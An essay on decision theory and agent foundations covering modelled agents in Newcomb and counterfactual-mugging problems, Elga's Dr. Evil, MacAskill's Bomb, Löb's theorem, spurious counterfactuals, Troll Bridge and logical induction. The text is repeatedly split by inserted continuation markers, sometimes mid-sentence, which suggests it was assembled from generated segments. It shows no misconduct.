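René Descartes looked for a belief that even an all-powerful deceiver could not make false, and settled on his own existence as a thinking thing ("I think, therefore I am"). *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 LessWrong post, uses a similar certainty to reject the modelled-agent argument. Its author is conscious, and we may stipulate that the simulated algorithm is not, so the author knows that they aren't the algorithm.

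Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" can't tell you whether you are the original or the predictor's model unless we stipulate that the model has no experiences. A conscious model could also think "I exist" and be right. Doubt about your own existence may well have to stop there, but you could still doubt whether you are in a room with two boxes or in the predictor's calculation.

eva_ replies that modelled agents don't have to be conscious, although her essay first defines a ghost as something that has an experience. They only have to believe that they are. An agent then can't treat its own belief that it is conscious as proof, because an unconscious model would hold the same belief and defend it in the same way. She accepts that this contradicts Descartes. The essay opens with her suspicion, as a child, that she might merely think that "I am" follows from "I think".

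One commenter answered her that a person can doubt the concept of "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, but not the experience itself. This seems to point to a gap in her reply. She treats consciousness as something an agent accepts because it finds itself believing in it. Her opponents think the experience itself is evidence, and an unconscious model has no experience. On their view, the model can cite everything the original cites and still lack some of the original's evidence. This doesn't affect the second premise, which concerns only what each of them cites, but it undermines the assumption that they have the same evidence.

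Even if the post's author is right about being real, that certainty doesn't help with the predictor. Suppose the author takes both boxes because of it. A model accurate enough to predict this must also reason from "I am conscious" to "I am not the model" to "take both", whether or not it feels anything, so the predictor leaves box B empty. If being conscious led the author to choose differently from the model, the predictor would be unreliable, which the set-up rules out. A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still take both boxes, since someone in front of real boxes does get $1,000 more by taking both than by taking only box B.

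### Whether the original has better evidence

Worries about consciousness disappear if the other agent is a living person, as in Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, who he knows never mislead anyone. They have put a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate is reading the same message, and its experiences are indistinguishable from his. They will torture the duplicate unless it acts in a way that corresponds to surrendering. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it exactly as likely that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and should surrender.

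Dr. Evil might object that he remembers being Dr. Evil and should trust his memory. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car and knows he will wake at 1:00, forget it, and wake again at 2:00. When O'Leary wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking. This would normally be good evidence that there wasn't one, but he knows he would remember none at 2:00 either.

Elga argues that any two positions within the same possible world deserve equal credence if they feel exactly alike. In his example, researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads while a man called Al sleeps, and they duplicate him whatever the result. When Al wakes, he should give heads a credence of 10 per cent. Learning that he is Al wouldn't change this, because the duplication doesn't depend on the coin. Elga also claims, controversially, that Al should stay at 10 per cent if he learns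 "either it was heads and I am Al, or it was tails and I am the duplicate".

To defend this step, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of them wake, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Elga thinks whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, because he knows that somebody was going to wake with these experiences. It follows that if heads-and-Al has probability *h*, tails-and-Al and tails-and-duplicate must have 9*h* each. Those two add up to 90 per cent, so *h* is 5 per cent, and heads-and-duplicate has the remaining 5 per cent. The probability of being Al is therefore 5 + 45 = 50 per cent.

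This supports eva_'s argument in Newcomb's problem, as long as the model's experiences are like the agent's, because the model and the actual agent are in the same world. In Counterfactual Mugging they are in different worlds, since the modelled agent that "sees" tails exists only if the coin landed heads. Elga calls it absurd to give equal credence to all positions that feel the same across different worlds, because everyone would then have to take seriously the idea that they were a brain in a vat. The probability of one half in the mugging therefore has to come from the fair coin and the claim that the agent would seem to see tails whichever way it landed.

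Timothy Williamson's theory of evidence threatens both uses. On this theory, as Weatherson describes it in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), an experience supplies evidence only if it is or produces knowledge. If a person knows that she has hands, that fact is part of her evidence and rules out her being a brain in a vat. The brain lacks this evidence even though everything seems the same to it. Similarly, an actual agent in front of an empty box may know that the box is empty, while the modelled agent only falsely believes that there is a box.

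Weatherson doesn't rest his case on this, since Elga would reject the theory. A defender of eva_ can also accept much of the theory and reply that knowing about the model destroys the knowledge the agent would otherwise get by looking, much as O'Leary's knowledge of the plan stops him from relying on his memory. A weaker reply is that a modelled agent would also claim to know that the box is empty. Williamson's supporters agree that the modelled agent would claim this, but say the claim would be mistaken.

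Weatherson mainly objects that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reasons to give each number the same precise probability, but someone wondering whether they are a duplicate has no such reasons. Weatherson thinks they should use a range of probabilities, perhaps from 0.4 to 0.6 or even from 0 to 1. They can treat the two possibilities alike by using the same range for each.

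He therefore denies that Al should stay at 10 per cent when only one of the two wakes. In his example, Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. At first she can give "the die landed 2" a probability of one in six. Then she hears that Mack has won, so she knows that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and her opinion about the die becomes as vague as her opinion about the horses. Al is in the same position because he knows that his coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

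This criticism also applies to the fair coin in Counterfactual Mugging. An agent that sees tails knows that the coin landed heads if and only if it is the modelled agent, so on Weatherson's view the agent's uncertainty about who it is may carry over to the coin. How much this matters depends on the range of *q*. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, every value is far above 1/101 and the agent should pay. If the range is 0 to 1, paying could be worth anything from a loss of $100 to a gain of $10,000, and the calculation doesn't settle whether to pay.

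Weatherson also shows that Elga's principle leads to conflicting conclusions when there are infinitely many duplicates. Morgan has one unseen number on her left leg and another on her right, and every pair of whole numbers belongs to some duplicate of her. Whatever the left number is, only finitely many whole numbers are less than or equal to it, so by Elga's principle the right number is almost certainly larger. But the same reasoning, starting from the right number, implies that the left number is almost certainly larger. This is a serious problem for the principle as a general rule, but it matters less to an agent that faces one predictor with one model.

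### What a modelled agent has to gain

The modelled agent never receives any of Omega's money. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* includes the objection that decision theorists usually assume self-interest, so an author who turned out to be the algorithm would care about the algorithm, not the person outside it. In the mugging, a wholly selfish agent that pays loses $100 if it is actual and gains nothing if it is the model. It should therefore refuse unless it is certain that it is the model, in which case it has no reason to choose either way.

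A little concern for the actual agent is enough to reverse this. If the modelled agent values a dollar for the actual agent as much as *c* dollars for itself, paying is better when 10,000*cq* > 100(1 − *q*). When *q* is one half, paying is better for any *c* above 0.01.

eva_ thinks that selfishness towards other versions of oneself is unwise in any case. She asks whether yesterday's self stole all of today's money to spend on cocaine. She also imagines tossing a coin and hiding the result, then offering a small bribe to "heads-you" and to "tails-you" to betray the other. But yesterday's self grows into today's, while a model may stop running as soon as it has chosen. These examples show that few people are selfish in this way, not that it would be inconsistent.

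Schwarz would be happy to give the agent this concern. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he discusses Twinky and her clone, who each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she wants to minimize their total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise. She can therefore stay silent and remain a causal decision theorist. Schwarz says that such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He and eva_ can agree about what the agent should care about and still disagree about the boxes, because he assumes that the agent making the choice is the actual one, not the predictor's model of it.

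A commenter on *Decision Theory but also Ghosts* noticed another weakness in the fourth premise. A predictor who can run a model can also reward or punish it. If Omega rewarded the modelled agent for refusing with something it valued at more than $9,900, an agent with *q* at one half would do better to refuse, even if it cared fully about the actual agent. eva_ called this "a valid complaint". She thinks the answer must be that coherent preferences concern only what is real, but admits that this answer also has to convince the modelled agent, which is confident that it is real.

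Elga writes that such incentives could lead Dr. Evil to prepare for the message by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences like his and each facing torture if it surrendered. Dr. Evil would then probably be one of those brains, and should refuse to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains that face torture unless they surrender, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions of his own. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the fate of the Earth depending on such a "brain race".

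### The bomb and the note

William MacAskill's case Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes it very harmful for an agent to be wrong about whether it is real or simulated. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and otherwise left that box empty. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes the case as specifying that she errs only once in a trillion trillion times, and that she left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

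On MacAskill's reading, functional decision theory recommends Left. An agent disposed to take Left almost never meets a bomb and almost always saves $100. This disposition is better on average as long as burning to death is less bad than losing about $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb, and he argues that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should take the better one.

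A defender of Left can answer that the agent is uncertain, because it may be the predictor's simulation. In that case, the note would belong only to the counterfactual being simulated. The predictor would have shown it to the simulation before predicting anything, and if the simulation took Left, she would never put the bomb there.

*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange between Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an anonymous correspondent, gives a similar example. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows the truth will send her a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she would not. To decide whether to send it, he has to imagine her reading the letter in a house without termites. If she would refuse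 to pay, he never sends the letter to a house without termites, so she reads it there only in his imagination. Soares says that the real world is never contradictory, but that predictions "can certainly place you in contradictory hypotheticals".

The reply works for Bomb only if the simulation had a note to read. If the predictor ran it without one, an agent holding the note knows that it isn't the simulation. The secret password could not prove this, but the note can, because the agent and the simulation have different evidence. The predictor based her decision on what the agent would do without a note, so the agent can have a policy of taking Left when there is no note and Right when there is one.

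If the simulation did read the same note, the causal calculation depends on what the agent already expects to do. If it expects to take Right, both the simulation and the actual agent read about a bomb, so its credence in being the simulation is one half. Taking Left would save the actual agent $100 if the choice is the simulation's and mean burning to death if the choice is the actual agent's, so the agent takes Right unless *D* is below $200. If it expects to take Left, the actual agent reads this note only when the predictor has made her one error in a trillion trillion, so the agent is almost certain that it is the simulation and takes Left as long as *D* is below about 10²⁶.

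Both expectations are self-confirming. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a causal agent can settle on the policy that is best to choose in advance, but they allow that it might settle on a different one. eva_ says that agents who reason her way take the box with the bomb, and admits that she isn't sure how they come to do so. With these figures, they will take it only if they already expect to. They also have to trust the predictor's stated error rate, because an agent that doubted everything, including that rate, would have no basis for a calculation.

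MacAskill could also stipulate that the agent knows it is the actual agent and not the simulation. Anyone who still recommended Left would then have to defend following the policy that was best in advance, in the one case where the agent knows that following it means burning to death.

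## False conclusions an agent can prove about its own choices

In Bomb, the agent's doubts come from what a predictor may have supposed about it. An agent can also suppose things about itself, by asking its self-model what would happen if it chose differently, and be badly misled even if every step of its reasoning is valid. Suppose it can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent that knows its own program can prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", and then take the $5 because of the proof. This is a spurious counterfactual, where an agent assigns an option a falsely low value that it can prove only because believing it stops the agent from taking that option. The proof relies on a theorem about what formal theories can prove about their own proofs.

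### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so some sentences of Peano arithmetic amount to claims about what Peano arithmetic can prove. Write □P for "Peano arithmetic proves P". Mathematicians generally believe that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, so they accept □P → P, "if P is provable, then P", for every sentence P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that Peano arithmetic itself can prove this conditional only when it can already prove P. In symbols,

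□(□P → P) → □P.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If Peano arithmetic could prove the plausible claim that "if the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis is false, Peano arithmetic would then prove a false statement.

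Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Kurt Gödel had constructed a sentence that asserts "I am not provable", which is true and unprovable if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts "I am provable" is provable. For such a sentence P, Peano arithmetic immediately proves □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P.

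The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable as well. Peano arithmetic can also check the proof of L, so it proves "L is provable". From these it proves P.
2. Peano arithmetic can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
3. Suppose that it also proves "if P is provable, then P". Combined with step 2, this gives "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. So L is provable.
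4. By step 1, P is provable.

### Why the agent takes the $5

The agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe chooses between $5 and $10, and receives whichever it takes. It can read its own source code and a complete description of its surroundings, including this payoff rule. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

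Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent will eventually find a proof that favours the $5, so it takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so "if I take the $10 I get $0" is true too.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
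5. The agent can work through steps 1 to 4 from its own source code, so it can prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The first four steps show only that P would be true if someone proved it, but by Löb's theorem that is enough to prove P.

The agent's conclusion is true in the logician's sense of "if", but it is the wrong answer to the question the agent needed to ask, which is what it would get by taking the $10. The agent can also prove "if I take the $10 I get $10" from the description of its surroundings. The two conditionals are consistent because the agent doesn't take the $10. But its program acts only on a proof that favours the $5, so proving the accurate conditional doesn't change its choice.

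The agent can't correct this by thinking longer, because the proof is valid. It can't learn from experience either, since it never takes the $10. People can have equally strange thoughts about options they reject. Someone sure of taking the $10 might say they would have to be blind to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant note that this does no harm, because the person still takes the $10. The agent's absurd belief is about the better option, so it loses $5.

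Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but a real search has to stop, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version for proofs of limited length. It also shows that self-fulfilling proofs can be useful. A program called FairBot cooperates with another program if it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that the other will cooperate with it. When two copies of FairBot meet and the limit is large enough, both find the proof and cooperate. An agent that rejected every self-fulfilling proof would avoid the spurious counterfactuals but would also lose this cooperation.

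### Why the order of the search matters

The first agent treats its options unequally, because it takes the $5 if it finds a certain proof and the $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that accepts the first proof it finds about what both options pay, then takes the option that pays more. If it looks at short proofs first, it quickly proves that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays $10, so it takes the $10. Step 1 of the argument above then fails, because even if P had a proof, the agent would have acted before reaching it.

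This works only while the accurate proof is shorter than the spurious one. The surroundings could pay the same amounts through a much more complicated program, which would make the accurate proof longer. A spurious proof needs only the fact that the agent doesn't take the $10, so it can avoid the complication and may then come first.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a procedure that searches in a different order. It starts with the best outcome and goes through the actions one by one, looking for a proof that the action leads to that outcome. If it finds none, it moves on to the next-best outcome. It returns the first action for which it finds a proof.

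This procedure can give bad advice about other programs. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and another program always chooses Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't choose Medium, so it also proves "if the program chooses Medium, it gets 3". If the procedure checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

The procedure does better when it reasons about itself. Suppose Peano arithmetic could prove that the procedure doesn't choose some action. It would then prove that this action leads to the best outcome, as it did with Medium. The procedure would have to choose that action, contradicting the proof, or choose another action already proved to lead to the best outcome. So either the procedure gets the best outcome, or there is no action that Peano arithmetic can prove it won't choose, and the proofs about payoffs are genuine. Following the procedure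 requires determining whether a proof exists anywhere in an infinite search, which no real program can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein present it as a definition of a good choice and note that it doesn't work well when outcomes depend on chance.

### A troll that punishes unsound reasoning

The Troll Bridge problem is difficult even for agents that avoid the mistake in five-and-ten. Abram Demski wrote it up and credits its main results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying off it. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows it up if and only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent uses Peano arithmetic to look for proofs of how many points each action yields, and takes the action with the highest number it can prove.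 If it finds no proofs, it stays off the bridge.

It can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, and that I cross anyway.
2. My program makes me cross only if I have found a proof that crossing pays more than −10.
3. The two proofs disagree about what crossing pays, so together they prove that I don't cross.
4. But I do cross, and Peano arithmetic can prove this by going through my program step by step. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.
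5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
6. So if "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, it is true.

By Löb's theorem, "if I cross the bridge, I get −10" is provable. The agent proves this and also proves that it gets 0 if it stays off, so it stays off.

The agent's logic has no flaw, and the agent has no evidence of one. It concludes that its logic is inconsistent only while supposing that it crosses, and it supposes this only to evaluate crossing. The doubt therefore arises only inside a counterfactual, like the modelled agent's sight of an empty box, except that here the agent produces it without a predictor. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent never crosses, so it never discovers that the bridge would have held.

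### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

One defence of the agent's refusal to cross is that it requires proof of safety before it acts. The bridge is safe only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The agent therefore has no proof that crossing is safe. Demski accepts that refusing is reasonable for such an agent, but he objects to its reasoning. He thinks it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, rather than certain of an explosion.

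Some readers defended the certainty too. They argued that someone who knows the agent's program and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion, so the agent has only understood what kind of agent it is. Another reader replied that this inference is right for an observer but wrong for an agent deciding what to do. That seems correct, because the agent reasons as if crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

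Demski compares this with a standard objection to evidential decision theory, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion both makes people smoke and gives them cancer. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. In Troll Bridge, crossing would be evidence of a fault in the agent's logic, and the fault would cause the explosion.

He also gives the example of a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would fail to complete the checkmate, so she doesn't make the move. One reader objected that a player whose skill varies from day to day may be right to avoid moves that need skilful play afterwards. Demski agrees that she can take her known weaknesses into account. Her mistake is to treat the move she is considering as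 further evidence that she plays badly, before she has worked out whether it is a good move.

The case against the agent is stronger in a version with probabilities. This agent gives probability 1 to whatever it proves and 0 to whatever it refutes. It normally takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays off the bridge in a tie. But if it becomes certain that it won't cross, it crosses, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. Suppose that "if I cross, I get −10" is provable. The agent then expects less from crossing than from staying, so if it crosses, it must be because it was certain it wouldn't, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent again becomes certain that crossing would pay −10.

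An agent that can weigh risks should do better than this. If it gives an explosion a probability of *e*, crossing has an expected value of 10(1 − *e*) − 10*e* points, which is positive whenever *e* is below one half. The agent in Troll Bridge would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. It would give up 10 points to avoid a loss that it has no independent reason to expect.

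Demski makes the same point in his later essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. An agent could reasonably stay off the bridge if it thought Peano arithmetic was probably inconsistent. But this agent refuses to cross no matter what probability it initially gave to inconsistency, which seems wrong. So refusing is defensible for an agent that acts only on proof, but a mistake for one that is supposed to balance risks.

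Limited reasoning protects an agent only if the agent misses this particular argument, which is short. A reader suggested that agents with limited reasoning might escape because they can't find every proof in Peano arithmetic, but Demski's version for them requires only that they find and accept this argument.

### Keeping the agent from knowing what it will do

In the five-and-ten problem, the trouble starts when the agent can prove that it won't take the $10. Designers can prevent this with the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. A consistent theory then contains no such proof, because the agent would make its conclusion false. So the agent can't derive "if I take the $10, I get $0" merely by proving that it won't take the $10.

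The drawback is that the rule commits the agent to acting against its own conclusions. If its logic turned out to be inconsistent, it might take a terrible action simply because it had proved that it wouldn't. In Troll Bridge, the troll can exploit this commitment by treating the rule as a bad reason for crossing. Dropping the rule would allow spurious proofs again, and Demski thinks these are much more common than trolls.

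Making an agent slightly unsure of its own action doesn't stop it from misjudging the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because an agent with damaged circuits would do many other foolish things. Its probabilities are all well defined, but it can't use them to judge the path on the right.

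The agent could instead try each action occasionally at random, without being able to predict when. Over many similar choices, it would sometimes take the $10 and learn that it pays $10. But it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person applying to be a security guard, interviewed by an excellent judge of character. An unpredictable theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might regard it as a one-off, but an applicant who was consistently willing to steal wouldn't get the job. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* adds that an agent that keeps experimenting at random would eventually press a button that destroyed the world, if there were one.

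Random exploration doesn't solve Troll Bridge either if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. The agent can reason that if it had proved crossing to be bad, it would cross only by exploring or because its logic was faulty, and in either case the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing is bad. Demski says that a learning agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points on each crossing, then find this argument and stop.

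### Supposing that one had different code

Jessica Taylor proposes changing what the agent supposes, an approach she calls policy-dependent source code. A robot learns that its source code is A, takes action X, and wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. If it holds its code fixed, it is supposing something impossible (a counterpossible), because A returns X. Taylor says the robot should instead suppose that it had a different policy and therefore different code, B, which it would have found when it looked at its source code. This supposition contains no contradiction, and a proof that A returns X doesn't show what would happen if the robot took Y.

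The supposed change has to include the past, because if the robot's code is B, then its programmers wrote B. The robot can no longer assume that what it sees depends only on what happened earlier. Taylor accepts this drawback, and says that Troll Bridge may still be a problem, depending on how the robot imagines the other code.

Demski objects that a world where the robot has different code may be a poor guide to its present choice. Suppose the left path has always paid $10 and the right path pays $5. The robot has learned to go left, so to consider going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite the same history. Perhaps such programs would exist mainly in worlds where the right path pays $100. The robot might then go right because of what it would earn in a very different world. Taylor replies that it is stranger to imagine that a program that always picks the best option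 had picked the worse one. This is a fair reply to someone who keeps the code fixed, but it doesn't explain which of the many worlds with different code the robot should consider.

A simpler proposal is for the agent to imagine a program exactly like its own except that it makes a given choice in the present situation. In five-and-ten, the agent then only has to prove how much a program that takes the $10 would receive. This proof doesn't involve Löb's theorem, and the agent takes the $10. But another program may cooperate only if it can verify that its cooperation makes the agent cooperate. An agent that imagines itself as a program with a fixed answer can't represent this link, so it defects, and so does the other program.

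### Drawing the logical connections

Graphical models of counterpossibles keep these links. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that follows causal decision theory defects, because defecting earns it 1 more whatever the other does. A logical graph has a single node for the algorithm they share, with arrows to both actions. A program that uses the graph therefore compares both cooperating, which gets it 2, with both defecting, which gets it 1, and cooperates.

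To use such a graph, the agent first has to draw it, which requires recognising its own algorithm in another program, even one written in a different programming language or made deliberately obscure. The agent also has to represent looser connections. Suppose the other program copies the agent 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With the right graph, the agent finds that cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. But Soares and Fallenstein have no general method for drawing that graph from a description of the two programs.

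The agent also needs to know how a change to one algorithm affects others that resemble it but don't contain a copy of it. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows that this is unclear even for one sum. Someone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 could mean that addition goes wrong only for this pair of numbers, that the plus sign stands for a different operation, or that "1048" names a different number. Each reading has different consequences for other sums. Schwarz raised the same problem about supposing that an agent's algorithm returned a different answer.

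The essay tentatively suggests discarding any supposed choice that leads to a contradiction. This won't help in the five-and-ten problem. If the agent's program takes the $5, supposing that it takes the $10 leads to a contradiction, so the agent would discard the better option.

### Valuing an action apart from what one can prove

Another way to stop the Troll Bridge argument is to let the agent value crossing differently from the payoff it would expect after learning that it crosses. The argument assumes that an agent which had proved "if I cross, I get −10" would cross only because of a fault or a special rule. If the agent could value crossing at 10 despite such a proof, it might cross for an ordinary reason, and the troll would leave the bridge intact. The first half of the argument then fails, so Löb's theorem can't be applied and the agent has no proof that crossing is bad.

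*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* favours a restricted form of this idea. An agent whose valuations could differ freely from its conditional expectations would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets it would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Demski therefore wants the two to agree in situations the agent actually meets, but allows them to differ inside a supposition such as "suppose I had proved that crossing is bad". In Troll Bridge, both can be 10 in the actual case. He admits he hasn't constructed a theory that makes them agree where they should.

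### What an agent can prove about its own soundness

Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent can justify its trust in its own proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that may act only when it has proved that certain conditions hold. Suppose the machine knows that another agent, which reasons correctly within the same formal system, has proved that they hold. The machine still can't conclude that they do, because it lacks the general principle that whatever the system proves is true. For the same reason, it can't draw that conclusion merely from knowing that it has proved them itself.

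The machine's designers could deal with these cases by letting it act whenever it proves that a proof exists. This would permit it to rely on the system without giving it an argument that the system is reliable. The paper goes further and proposes formal systems that effectively verify their own soundness, provided they are arithmetically sound, but someone who already doubts the system will also doubt that condition.

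Probabilistic agents can have a weaker kind of self-trust. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it does more computation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains it as a relaxed version of the rule against Dutch books. A bookmaker who can do more mathematics than an agent can always win money from it, so logical induction requires only that the agent's beliefs not be easy to exploit.

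Once a logical inductor has run for long enough, it roughly relies on its own later probabilities. Conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above 90 per cent, it now gives the sentence a probability of at least about 90 per cent. This is weaker than □P → P, because the later probability can be high even when the sentence is false. Early on, the inductor's probabilities can be almost anything.

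*Understanding Trust* defines an agent as trusting its later self if it doesn't prefer to change how that self will choose. The results apply to updateless agents that maximise expected utility, and Demski and colleagues present them as mathematical sketches.

The simplest result is that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is an equally good one with the same behaviour and no modification. But this agent settles everything in one calculation, so its earlier self never has to rely on a later one. Demski and colleagues want a result for agents that can't predict their later decisions and have to trust their later selves because of how those selves reason.

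Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that chooses each response separately. Such an agent can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose that it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased but a message telling it when it has reached the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks that it will probably press red on the other occasion, it does better by pressing red now, and so can end up with $5 instead of $10. To rule this out, one theorem assumes that whenever another policy is at least as good overall, the agent also judges each of that policy's responses to be at least as good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent's trust in itself then rests on an assumption that its decisions are good.

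Their main theorem replaces this with five narrower assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes exactly one response, somewhere else in the policy, and doesn't cause further modifications.
- Making the change is worth the same as doing something outwardly identical when the other response was already going to be the new one.
- If the agent leaves the other response to a calculation that picks the best pair of responses, it expects to do at least as well as that best pair.
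- The agent is certain that its best response in the other situation, considered alone, is also the best one when it chooses the two together without modifying itself.
- It is certain that it picks the response with the highest expected utility in each situation, though it needn't know which response that is.

By the second assumption, forcing a response is worth no more than already having it. Already having it is worth no more than having the best available response, and by the next two assumptions the agent expects to do at least as well by maximising. From the last assumption, the agent concludes that it will maximise anyway, so it has nothing to gain by modifying itself.

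Demski and colleagues regard the third assumption as very strong. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities. They mention a framework for handling this consistently, but a real computer couldn't run it. And because the calculation conditions on actions, the agent must not already know which action it will take, so the theorem doesn't help the agent in five-and-ten.

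All the values and probabilities in these theorems are the agent's own. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs could therefore satisfy every assumption, see no reason to change how it chooses, and keep making poor choices.

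## Which of its own calculations an agent should set aside

An updateless agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it had before it made its observations. When Omega tosses an ordinary coin, those are the beliefs the agent had before it learned how the coin landed. When Omega replaces the coin with arithmetic that the agent can do itself, it is much harder to say which beliefs the agent should use.

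In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, Omega uses the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 if the digit had been even. The agent doesn't know the digit when it hears the rules, but it has time to calculate it before answering.

If the agent starts by thinking the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, as with the coin. The agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is 8. Unlike an ordinary coin, which could have landed the other way, this digit could not have been odd, so paying now looks like a loss of $100.

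Suppose Omega had used the next digit, which is 5. Omega then has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. With a coin, Omega can run a model of the agent and give it the input "tails". But this agent calculates the parity itself, and a correct calculation gives "odd", so Omega has to suppose that the agent's calculation returned a false result.

This is the clearest form of the problem of counterfactual artefacts. An agent that sees an empty box can doubt its eyes and still trust its reasoning. Here the false belief comes from the same reasoning the agent would normally use to check it.

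### Whether the modelled agent calculates correctly

Wei Dai at first argued that the agent should act on its calculation. Before the agent can work out the digit, it should want its later self to pay if it calculates that the digit is odd and refuse if it calculates that the digit is even. If the digit is odd, the modelled agent will work this out and pay, so Omega will hand over the $10,000. If the digit is even, the actual agent will refuse and keep its $100.

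This assumes that the modelled agent also calculates correctly. That agent hears Omega say that the digit is even, calculates that it is odd, and can infer that it is only a model and has no real money to lose. Nesov replied that Omega is asking about a case in which the digit is even, so the modelled agent can't find that it is odd. He pictures the supposition as surgery on the agent's program, in which Omega replaces the step that works out the parity with the answer "even" and runs the rest.

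Starting from equal chances of an odd and an even digit, the policies have these average payoffs:

| Policy | Modelled agent calculates correctly | Omega replaces the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever the result | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the result is "odd" | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

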